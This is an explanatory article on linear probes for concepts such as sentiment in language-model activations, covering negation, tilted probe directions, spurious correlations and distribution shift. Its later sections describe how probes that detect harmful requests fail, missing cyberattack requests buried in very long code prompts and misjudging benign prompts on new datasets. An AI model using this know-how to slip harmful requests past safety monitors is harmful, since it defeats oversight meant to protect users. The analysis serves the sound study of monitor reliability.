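Scores for individual phrases show a similar pattern. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), "good" has a sentiment score of 0.556, and most negators lower the scores of positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points. That would put "not good" between −0.24 and −0.44. Most negators raise the scores of negative words by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so a word with a hypothetical score of −0.8 would end up about neutral, between −0.1 and 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with this by accepting either "positive"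 or "neutral" for "The food is not poor."

Negation is a problem for a linear probe at layer 0, even with agreed labels. Each token's vector at that layer doesn't depend on the other words, so adding "not" to a sentence changes the probe's score by the same amount whether the adjective is "wonderful" or "terrible". If the probe ranks "wonderful" above "terrible", it must also rank "not wonderful" above "not terrible", which is the wrong order, so no choice of weights and threshold can classify all four correctly.

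A probe that treats "not" as a negative word can classify "wonderful", "terrible" and "not wonderful" correctly, but it gets "not terrible" wrong. Suppose "wonderful" adds 2 to the score, "terrible" adds −2 and "not" adds −3, and the probe labels scores above 0 positive and scores below 0 negative. Then "not wonderful" scores −1 and "not terrible" scores −5, the lowest score of the four.

Language models may take a similar shortcut with single words. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) tested them on words with a negating prefix or suffix, and on sentences containing such words. The models were more accurate on the negative examples than on the positive ones, which suggests that they treat the affix itself as a sign of negative sentiment. A model that does this would misclassify a positive word like "flawless".

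Later layers can solve the problem, because attention heads have by then moved information from "not" to the words after it. Leung trained a second set of probes on 192 sentences, some with negation and some without, and tested them on 64 others. Accuracy was exactly 50% at layer 0, still only 56% at layer 3, then 88% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 8. (Leung counted "not terrible" as positive, so the probes learned a labelling that some readers would dispute.)

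Those probes had negated sentences in their training data. A probe trained only on plain sentences might fail even at layer 8, since the direction that separates "good" from "bad" may not also separate "not good" from "not bad". Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test, using directions derived from adjectives without negation. In 27 short examples such as "Don't doubt it.", they compared the sentiment score of the negated word, here "doubt", at layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

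The score changed sign in all 27 examples with logistic regression, and in 26 of them (96%) with either the DAS or the 2-means direction. In the preprint, Tigges and colleagues also reported that it changed sign in 89% of cases with the mean-difference direction, which many probes use, and in 78% with the direction along which the activations vary most.

When "doubt" is negated, a probe applied to it in the first layer gives the sentiment of the word alone, and the same direction usually gives the opposite answer nine layers later. The flipped scores were often weaker: the median flip was 86% of the size of the initial score for logistic regression and 45% for the mean difference. Negated words may therefore score closer to the threshold than plain ones, so a badly placed threshold would affect them first.

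Reading from a later layer doesn't help if the negation comes after the word. In a left-to-right model, the activation at "awful" in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is the same at every layer as it would be if the sentence ended "and it was". A probe has to read a later token to get this right, and a probe that averages over all tokens still includes the activation at "awful", which doesn't reflect the negation. This follows from how the models work, but finding out how often it causes errors would take a test on real probes.

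Two studies from 2026 looked at negation in language models, though neither was about sentiment. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models preferred the correct answer for 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

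However, adding the negation shifted the models' scores towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but often not far enough to make them answer correctly. Suppose a model scores "frog" 5 points above "mammal" without "not" and 1 point above it with "not". The model has responded to the negation, but it still gives the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads in later layers, which promote words associated with the negated concept ("frog" for "amphibian"). When they blocked later heads from bringing in information from most other tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. If something similar happens with sentiment, a probe at a middle layer could correctly label "not good" negative even when the model goes on to call it positive.

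Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that negation has its own direction. They averaged the difference in activations between 150 negated sentences and the same sentences without negation, then added this average to the activations of six models during translation. With English source sentences, adding it produced a negated translation in 87% to 99% of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77% to 95%. Random directions typically had no effect.

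A model could store "good" and "negated" along separate directions for several layers before combining them. A linear probe on those layers could only add the two together, which is the same problem it has at layer 0. Leung's probe accuracy rises between layers 0 and 8, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Is it the probe's mistake?

When a probe's output disagrees with the label on a plain sentence, the label may be doubtful, the language model may represent the sentiment incorrectly, or the model may represent it correctly but the probe fails to detect it. Only the last of these is a probe failure.

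Asking several people is enough to check a sentence's label. If they disagree, or want to answer "neutral", the sentence isn't a plain case of positive or negative sentiment and shouldn't count against the probe.

To separate the other two, we can ask the model itself. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses a sentiment margin, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

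margin = log P("positive") − log P("negative")

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 3%, the margin is log 20, or about 3. A positive margin means that the model prefers "positive". Here are three possible outcomes for "I love this.", with invented numbers:

| Probe's score | Model's margin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.0 | The model read the sentence correctly and the probe didn't |
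| −0.4 | −3.0 | The model misread the sentence, and the probe may have read the model accurately |
| 0.8 | −3.0 | The probe found the right sentiment, but later layers led the model to the wrong answer |

Zhou and colleagues' results raise the possibility in the last row, so a wrong answer from the model doesn't prove that the sentiment was missing from its activations.

The question about sentiment should come after the text. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" at the end, which in a left-to-right model leaves the text's activations unchanged, so the probe and the model's answer depend on the same activations. An instruction at the beginning changes those activations and can make sentiment much easier for a probe to read, as Maheswaran and Desarkar found for emotions in Twitter posts.

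The model's answer can also have a badly placed cut-off. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tried to correct the answers of two small Qwen models on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Classifiers that used the margin and eight emotion scores did better than the models' own answers, but they didn't consistently beat classifiers that used the margin alone. A classifier that uses only the margin can do little except move the cut-off, so in some cases moving it apparently accounted for most of the improvement. A margin of −0.2 on "I love this." is therefore weak evidence that the model misread it, especially if the margin for "I hate this." is −6.

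For some inputs in the first table, the likely cause of the error is clear before any testing. A neutral statement has no correct label in a two-class test, so the problem is in the labeling. "Not terrible" has a similar problem. "Not good" is a fair test, and the model's margin can show whether the model or the probe got it wrong.

Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" doesn't change the sentiment a sentence expresses, so the label usually stays correct. If both the margin and the probe's score change with the name, the model probably associates the name with positive or negative sentiment. If only the probe's score changes, the probe is relying on an association that the model doesn't use when it answers. The same comparison works when "Perfect." replaces "Flawless."

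It is harder to predict how a probe will classify "I would buy it again." Most people would call the sentence positive, and the closest evidence suggests a probe might too. Lee and Kondor's transferred probe still did well on texts without the most indicative sentiment words. But many of those texts may have contained other evaluative words, so this doesn't show that a probe can recognise praise that has none.

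"I love this." is the best test because nobody would dispute that it is positive. If the model also gives it a large positive margin but the probe labels it negative, the probe must be wrong.

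## Why can an accurate probe point away from the concept?

A probe is trained to separate the labelled texts, and the direction that separates them best often differs from the concept's direction, because activations also vary with style, topic and length. A probe that corrects for this variation can be more accurate than one that points straight along the concept, but the correction only works on texts that vary in the same way as the training texts. On a plain sentence that differs from them in some other way, the correction can cause an error that the probe would not otherwise have made.

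### The best direction for two noisy clusters

Suppose the activations of positive texts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₁, and those of negative texts follow one with mean μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ measure how much each coordinate of the activation varies, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together.

If the classes are equally common, the best way to label an activation x is to ask which cluster is more likely to produce it. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is

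log p(x | positive) − log p(x | negative) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

Each likelihood on its own contains squares of x's entries. These are the same for both clusters because the spread is the same, so they disappear in the subtraction. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is a linear probe with the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how Llama-2 models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression finds the same direction on such data given unlimited examples. When the spread is equal in all directions, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the mean difference. Otherwise, it tilts the probe away from the mean difference.

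Here is an invented example with two entries. Sentiment lies along (1, 0), so the average positive review is at (1, 0) and the average negative one at (−1, 0). Review style, say from formal to chatty, varies along n = (0.8, 0.6) and has nothing to do with whether a review is positive. There is also a little random variation in every direction:

Σ = 0.1·I + 0.9·nnᵀ = [0.676, 0.432; 0.432, 0.424]

Σ⁻¹ = [4.24, −4.32; −4.32, 6.76]

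The mean difference is (2, 0), and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives (8.48, −8.64). Only the direction matters, so we can divide by 20 and use w = (0.424, −0.432). This direction is about 45 degrees away from the concept.

The negative weight on the second entry makes the tilted probe less sensitive to style. That entry averages 0 in both classes, so it carries no sentiment, but it does vary with style. A chatty review raises both entries, so subtracting the second removes most of what style added to the first. One unit of style changes the tilted probe's score by only 0.08, while the average positive review scores 0.424. The mean-difference probe reads only the first entry, so the same change in style moves its score by 0.8, while its average positive review scores 1.

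This makes a large difference to accuracy. The mean-difference probe's average positive score is 1.22 standard deviations above the threshold, so it labels 89% of the reviews correctly. For the tilted probe the figure is 2.06 standard deviations, or 98%. (A probe along (0.6, −0.8) would ignore style completely, but it would also lose more of the sentiment, and its accuracy would be 97%.)

The tilt comes entirely from the correlation between the two entries. If we shuffled the second entry among the reviews in each class, the class averages would stay the same, but the correlation would vanish and logistic regression would find (1, 0).

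### How each probe fails on a plain text

Suppose two plain positive texts differ from the average positive review, the first by (0, 2) and the second by (−1.6, −1.2).

| Text | Activation | Tilted probe (98% accurate) | Mean-difference probe (89% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average positive review | (1, 0) | 0.42 | 1 |
| Average negative review | (−1, 0) | −0.42 | −1 |
| Plain positive text, shifted by (0, 2) | (1, 2) | −0.44 (wrong) | 1 |
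| Plain positive text, shifted by (−1.6, −1.2) | (−0.6, −1.2) | 0.26 | −0.6 (wrong) |

The text at (1, 2) has the same amount of sentiment as the average positive review. Something else about it, perhaps its length, has added 2 to the second entry. The tilted probe subtracts 0.86 for this, as it would for chatty style, which puts the text's score slightly below that of the average negative review. Lowering the threshold enough to label this text positive would also mislabel more than half of the negative reviews.

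The shift of (−1.6, −1.2) moves the text two units along the style direction, toward formal writing. The tilted probe mostly cancels this shift, but the mean-difference probe scores it as negative sentiment. So neither probe is reliable under every shift.

The shift of (0, 2) is much more unusual than the shift in style, though. Two units of style is two standard deviations, and plenty of training reviews are that formal. The shift of (0, 2) is 5.2 standard deviations when we allow for how the entries vary together, and fewer than one in 700,000 positive reviews would be that far from their average. A test set taken from the same reviews would almost certainly contain none of them, so the 98% accuracy doesn't measure how well the probe classifies them.

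The tilted probe mislabels the text at (1, 2) as negative, but that label would be the better guess if the text were a review from the same source as the training reviews. Measured by the spread of those reviews, the text is 5.2 standard deviations from the average positive review but only 3.1 from the average negative one.

Only measurement can show which of these shifts "I love this." resembles, and the result may depend on the model and the layer. The example shows only that a very accurate probe could misclassify "I love this." while a clearly less accurate probe classifies it correctly.

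### Mean difference or logistic regression?

Marks and Tegmark prefer to find a concept's direction with the mean difference, which subtracts one class average from the other. A second feature that is independent of the label has the same average in both classes, so the subtraction removes it. Logistic regression instead tilts the probe's direction away from the second feature to reduce its interference, as in the example above.

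They tilt the mean-difference direction, multiplying it by Σ⁻¹, only when they test the probe on held-out statements from its own training set. Leaving this correction out for other datasets is sensible, because the training set's Σ may not accurately describe how their statements vary.

Their main evidence comes from changing a model's activations. They showed Llama-2 models a statement such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and had them label it true or false. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means that it labelled false statements true as confidently as it does genuine true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for directions trained on statements about which country a city is in:

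| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mean difference had several times as much effect as the other probe. This advantage almost disappeared in the 70B model.

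The sentiment example suggests one reason for such a gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For the tilted probe, the equivalent shift in sentiment is (0.98, −1.00), which moves the average negative review from (−1, 0) to (−0.02, −1.00). The probe now scores the review like an average positive one, but its sentiment has only risen from −1 to about 0. The mean-difference shift is (2, 0), which moves the review to (1, 0), the position of the average positive review.

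Even so, the direction with the larger effect may not represent the concept. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from texts that ended in a likely word and texts that ended in an unlikely one. In the 13B model this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although a probe trained on those texts was poor at telling true statements from false ones overall. They suggest that the direction had these effects because the true Spanish statements were also much more probable as text.

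There are other reasons not to treat the mean difference as the safe choice. In the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, it generalised worse than logistic regression. Tigges and colleagues swapped values in Pythia-1.4b and found that 2-means, a similar method, had no advantage over logistic regression for sentiment.

### Words and topics that come with the label

The case for the mean difference depends on the other features being independent of the label, and in real training sets they often aren't. Suppose 80% of the positive reviews are about comedies and 80% of the negative ones are about horror films. The first entry of the activation is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the second is 1 for comedy and −1 for horror. The class averages are then (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), so the mean-difference probe gives genre 60% as much weight as sentiment. A mildly positive sentence about a horror film,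 at (0.5, −1), scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the probe labels it negative.

Logistic regression gets this example right if it trains for long enough. The first entry separates the training reviews perfectly, and both genres occur in both classes, so giving weight to genre would bring some reviews closer to the boundary. But if the first entry were noisy, genre would help to label the reviews that the first entry left uncertain, and logistic regression would use it too. Using genre would help on more reviews from the same source, but it would be a bad strategy for a sentence about a horror film or one that isn't about a film.

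Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much such a correlation hurts probes for gender. They trained probes to tell whether a sentence was about a man or a woman, using data in which only 30% of the sentences mentioned gender. When they selected the training sentences so that gender correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait, AUROC on balanced test sentences fell from 0.699 to 0.615. This is decent evidence that such a correlation hurts probes, but it doesn't establish how the harm grows as the correlation gets stronger, because they took only one sample at each level of correlation and a weak correlation gave a slightly better result than none.

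When every sentence mentioned gender explicitly, the correlation did no visible harm. This is mildly reassuring for plain cases, since "love" in "I love this." is as explicit as "woman" in a sentence about a woman, although those probes had trained on hundreds of sentences just like the ones in the test.

### How borderline texts can set the direction

A probe may also use other features even when the concept is perfectly clear in the activations and those features can't improve accuracy. This is because a logistic regression fit depends most on the texts that are hardest to classify.

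During training, each text pulls on the weights in proportion to the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the probe's current probability that the text is positive. A positive review at 98% has a gap of 0.02. A borderline one at 60% has a gap of 0.4, so it pulls 20 times as hard. If some direction separates the classes perfectly and there is no penalty on large weights, the clear cases eventually stop affecting the boundary. The probe approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is the one farthest from its nearest training texts.

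Suppose there are 1,000 clearly positive reviews at (4, 0) and 1,000 clearly negative ones at (−4, 0), where the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is genre. Add one borderline positive review at (1, 0.5) and one borderline negative review at (−1, −0.5). Probes along (1, 0) and (0.894, 0.447) both label all 2,002 reviews correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.118. Training therefore favours the second, even though it points 27 degrees away from the sentiment direction.

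Genre is related to sentiment in only two of these reviews, and those two determine the probe's direction. Adding another thousand clear reviews at the same two points would not change it. A plain positive sentence from an unfamiliar genre might lie at (2, −5). Its sentiment value is twice that of the borderline positive review, but the probe scores it 1.79 − 2.24 = −0.45 and labels it negative. The mean-difference direction is almost exactly (1, 0), because the two borderline reviews barely affect the averages, so it classifies the sentence correctly.

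Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this result. They suppose that some entries of the activation depend only on the concept and separate the classes perfectly, while the other entries depend only on something else. The widest-margin probe that uses only the concept entries has certain texts closest to its boundary. If the other entries happen to separate those texts by label, a widest-margin probe that can use all the entries will give the non-concept entries some weight.

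An accurate probe can point away from the concept because a small tilt takes little weight off the concept and adds much more to another feature. Kumar and colleagues multiply the probe's original weights by a number α just below 1 and give the other entries a weight of √(1 − α²) times the original length. With α = 0.99, the probe loses 1% of its weight on the concept and gains a weight of 14% on the other feature. If the other feature sorts the borderline texts correctly, a small enough tilt of this kind always widens the margin. When the concept takes up a single entry, they also prove the converse, that the probe uses the other feature only if that feature sorts the borderline texts correctly.

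The proof assumes perfect separation, unlimited training and no penalty on the weights. Perfect separation is fairly easy to achieve, because with 4,096 entries per activation, some weighted sum can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts, even a random one. Hai and Li's probes, for example, had an AUROC of about 1 on their own training data, even though 70% of the sentences had random labels. A penalty makes the result less extreme because it keeps the weights small, so the clear cases still affect the probe's direction. If the classes are equally common, a very heavy penalty pushes logistic regression towards the mean difference.

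Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises without these assumptions. One of their datasets consisted of tweets labeled for sentiment and the author's race. They trained a sentiment classifier only on tweets by people of one race, so that it made no use of race. Then they trained a linear probe for race on the same activations, removed the probe's direction, and repeated this many times. When the two labels were correlated in the probes' training data, the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell below 60%, which suggests that the probes had found sentiment as well as race.

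The race probes had evidently picked up a lot of sentiment. The same thing happened with probes for negation words in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. Removing those probes' directions reduced the task classifier to guessing at every level of correlation tested, but not when the two labels were uncorrelated. Because each experiment removed many directions in turn, we can't tell from these results how far any single probe had tilted. But they show that a probe for one label can pick up another, and the proof applies equally to a sentiment probe that picks up the author's race.

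### Many directions can carry one label

An informal experiment on GPT-2 shows that a probe's direction can miss much of a concept. A linear classifier distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy, using activations from the middle of the model. After the experimenter removed the classifier's direction from the activations, a new classifier still reached 90%. The removal hardly changed GPT-2's generated text, and the model's use of gender changed only after more than five such removals.

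A different method found one direction that mattered much more. It trained a classifier to predict gender while adjusting the removed direction to make that prediction fail. Removing the resulting direction reduced accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was appropriate. The cosine similarity between this direction and the ordinary classifier's was 0.6, so they were about 53 degrees apart.

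The two-entry sentiment example behaves similarly. If we remove the tilted probe's direction, a new probe can still classify 76% of the reviews correctly, because the class averages still differ along the remaining direction. If we remove the mean difference direction instead, the averages become equal and no linear probe can do better than guessing. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark quote, shows that whenever all the classes have the same average, the best linear predictor gives every text the same answer.

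Two researchers can train accurate probes for the same concept and get quite different directions. The probes will agree on most of the test set, since both are accurate there. But they may disagree on a plain sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers can't tell from the test scores which probe is right.

### A theory of when bias probes fail

Hai and Li have worked out how several of these causes affect a probe's score. They studied probes for gender, race, religion and age in six models, including four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Their theory starts from two Gaussian clusters with a shared Σ, as in the sentiment example, and measures the distance s between the class averages in units of the spread:

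s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

The best possible AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

They extend this to a concept entangled with another feature. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two directions and η² the variance of the other feature relative to the background noise. If s is the separation without the other feature, the best probe has a separation s* given by

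s*² = s² (1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²))

The mean-difference probe, which points exactly along the concept, has an AUROC of only Φ(s/√(2(1 + ρ²η²))). In the sentiment example, where s² = 40, ρ = 0.8 and η² = 9, its AUROC is 0.957, compared with 0.998 for the tilted probe. If style varied more, the mean-difference probe's AUROC would fall towards 0.5, while the tilted probe's would never fall below 0.996. In simulations, the AUROC of trained probes was within 0.005 of the formula for the best probe, so training does find the tilt, at least when the data fit the theory.

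Hai and Li found that probes on real activations classify sentences with an explicit marker almost perfectly. When they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in a phrase such as "man" or "woman", AUROC rounded to 1.000 for every attribute in every model. AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73 in a mixture where only 30% of the sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels.

Most of that drop comes from pairs of sentences in which neither has a marker, not from the probe's direction. If one sentence is drawn at random from each class, both have a marker in 9% of pairs, and a perfect probe ranks these correctly. It also ranks correctly the 42% in which only one has a marker, because unmarked sentences score in the middle. In the other 49%, neither has a marker, and the probe ranks half of the pairs correctly by chance. This gives a ceiling of 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, and the direction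 that reaches it is the same Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) as before. Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap, between 0.03 and 0.08, to having only 300 training sentences. More flexible classifiers usually did worse than linear ones on this amount of data.

A probe's direction can therefore be good even if its AUROC is low, or bad even if its AUROC is 1.000. The measured separations ranged from about 8 to 40. With a separation of s = 16, a probe could point 60 degrees away from the best direction and its AUROC would still round to 1.000. This angle is measured after rescaling so that the spread is equal in all directions.

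Hai and Li also found some evidence that a probe's direction can contain more than the concept. They trained their gender probes on sentences in which every profession appeared equally often with men and with women, so profession could not predict the label. When they applied the probes to 160 sentences about professions that didn't mention gender, the probes still tended to separate stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. This may not be an error in the probes, however. If a model represents a nurse of unspecified gender as probably a woman, a probe that scores the sentence as female is measuring that representation correctly.

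## Why does a probe's score change on inputs unlike its training data?

"I love this." is an unusual input for a probe trained on film reviews, even though a reader easily understands it. It is much shorter than most reviews, it doesn't mention a film, and the token that the probe reads comes near the start of the text. Any of these differences can change the probe's score, even if the model represents the sentiment well. A new threshold can fix the problem if the scores of all plain sentences shift together, but not if the shift changes the order of praise and complaints in the ranking.

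Researchers have measured how distribution shift (a systematic difference between a probe's training inputs and its later ones) affects probes for harmful requests, language proficiency and factual truth. For sentiment probes and plain sentences, the predictions in the next few paragraphs are mostly inferences from how models and probes work.

### How a plain sentence differs from a review

Length matters most for probes that average over tokens, because a short text has fewer tokens to average out the noise. Suppose tokens in positive texts score 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores vary independently, the average over a 200-token review has a standard deviation of 0.14, and 98% of positive reviews score above 0. Over four tokens, the standard deviation is 1, and only 62% of positive texts score above 0, even though the probe's direction is equally good in both cases.

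However, plain sentences have an advantage because sentiment words make up a larger share of their tokens. In "I love this.", "love" is one of four tokens, while a review may include paragraphs about the plot. The difference in length between plain sentences and the training data is small for SST-2 and large for the longer IMDB reviews, which Di Palma and colleagues also used.

The clearest measurements of averaging's effect come from the opposite shift, from short texts to long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, on data with no long prompts. The linear probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short requests. It missed 99.13% when they placed such requests next to or between large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

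For example, if a request has 100 tokens that score 5 each and the code has 900,000 tokens that score −1 each, the average score is about −0.999, so the request has almost no effect on it.

Another of their probes scores tokens with a linear probe trained in the same way, but it keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so a linear direction could still pick out the request. However, it raised more false alarms, flagging 13.55% of innocent long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

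Changing the training data can also solve the problem. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of long attacks when trained without long prompts and 1.34% when trained with them. These figures show how much the effect of averaging can depend on length, but they don't measure how often a probe trained on long reviews would miss short sentences.

A last-token probe also reads something different in a plain sentence than in a review. By the end of a review, attention heads may have gathered sentiment from hundreds of earlier tokens, as they do at commas. The full stop in "I love this." follows only three tokens. Without the full stop, the probe reads "this" instead. A probe trained on texts that nearly all end in a full stop has had little chance to learn to ignore that difference.

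Models also produce a few extremely large activation values near the start of a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in two entries of the activation in LLaMA2-13B, and only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at punctuation and at words such as "and". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activation can become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these spikes through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers create them, and they last through the middle layers, where probes often read, until late layers cancel them.

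If a probe averages activations over tokens, a very large activation at the first token makes its score depend on the length of the text. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1,000 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere, and the probe gives this entry a weight of 0.01. The entry averages 5 over a 200-token review, which adds 0.05 to the score, but 250 over a four-token sentence, which adds 2.5. This could make the probe label "I hate this." positive. If the weight were −0.01, the probe could label "I love this." negative.

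A last-token probe avoids the first token, but it can still read a spike at a full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has its spike at the first full stop if the text doesn't begin with the special start token. In "I love this." that full stop is also the last token, so the probe reads the spike. In a review of several sentences, the spike comes earlier and the probe reads an ordinary full stop at the end. Adding the start token moves the spike to that token, so a minor software setting could affect whether the probe labels the short sentence correctly.

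A spike at the full stop may also leave less sentiment for the probe to read. Each layer rescales the activation before using it, and Sun and colleagues found that this rescaling makes a spiking token's activation nearly constant. Later layers therefore receive almost the same input at the full stop in "I love this." and "I hate this.", so they can add little there that distinguishes the two sentences.

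Finally, a plain sentence lacks the style of a review. Suppose all plain sentences differ from reviews by the same shift of (0, 2) that caused the tilted probe's errors in the previous section. Plain praise then scores −0.44, and plain criticism, at (−1, 2), scores −1.29. The probe labels both negative but still scores praise higher, so a threshold of −0.86 would separate them. This threshold would only work for plain sentences, because it would label the average negative review positive.

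### Misplaced thresholds and wrong directions

To see whether a new threshold would help, we need the scores of several plain sentences from both classes. Here are invented scores from two probes:

| Sentence | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| "I love this." | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "This is great." | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| "I hate this." | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| "This is awful." | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Correct with the threshold at 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
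| Correct with the best threshold | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 |

Both probes give "I love this." the same score and get half of the sentences right. Probe A ranks all the praise above all the criticism, so we can fix it by using labelled examples of the new kind of text to choose a new threshold (recalibration). Probe B scores "I hate this." above "I love this.", so no threshold can label both correctly. Fixing Probe B requires a different direction, or activations from a layer or token where the sentiment is clearer.

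Accuracy alone often can't distinguish these failures. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data, leaving some with almost no correct answers.

If a test set contains only malicious inputs, a threshold that is too high can alone bring accuracy close to zero. If half the inputs are harmless, a probe that scores every malicious input above every harmless one gets at least 50% right wherever the threshold is, so an accuracy near zero would mean that the ranking had largely reversed.

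### Harmful-request probes on new prompts

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) reports both kinds of evidence. Tsatsos trained logistic regression probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts use the same alarming words as the unsafe ones, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe).

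He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, using 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. He tried two thresholds, the default of 0 and the score that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts caught, default threshold | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Benign prompts flagged, default threshold | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
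| Toxic prompts caught, 90% threshold from XSTest | 19% | 22% | 22% | 34% |
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| AUROC on OR-Bench | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |

A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts get lower scores. Part of this gap may come from overfitting. The 90% threshold is stricter than the default, so the default must catch more than 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. With an AUROC of about 0.9, we would expect the default to catch only about 80% of unsafe prompts that the probe hadn't seen. This suggests that Tsatsos set the 90% threshold on the probe's training prompts, where the probe would separate safe from unsafe prompts better than it would on new ones.

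Recalibration wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the ranking also got worse. If the scores of each class follow bell curves with equal spread, we can calculate how well the best threshold would do from the AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts would be about 83% on XSTest and 62% on OR-Bench. For Qwen2.5-32B, which had the best ranking, it would fall from 85% to 76%.

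AUROC also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the probes fail to detect harmful requests. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with 500 ordinary instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of those instructions. They mainly misjudge benign prompts that sound harmful, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly respond to the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels also come from automatic moderation, so some of the apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

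The study also has an example closer to a pure threshold failure. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to a model that DeepSeek had made by training the original model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the new model, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. Yet the probes flagged 38–68% of benign but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%. They ranked prompts about as well as before, so the main problem must have been that scores had moved relative to the threshold.

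A rotation of this size can leave a probe's scores nearly unchanged because a score depends only on movement along the probe's weight vector. If the average activation for unsafe prompts moves at right angles to that vector, its direction from the average for safe prompts changes, but its score stays the same. Changing the prompts hurt the ranking much more than changing the model did.

### Essays from new collections

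Language-proficiency probes also did much worse on texts from new sources. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, to train and test probes that predict each writer's level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) upwards. They tested the probes on held-out essays from the same collections, then retrained them with one whole collection left out and tested them on that collection.

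The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. The average fell from 0.587 on the familiar collections to 0.379 on new ones. These averages include non-linear probes, whose scores fell similarly. On Qwen3-4B, averaged over layers, logistic regression fell from 0.659 to 0.381, and a small neural network from 0.674 to 0.396.

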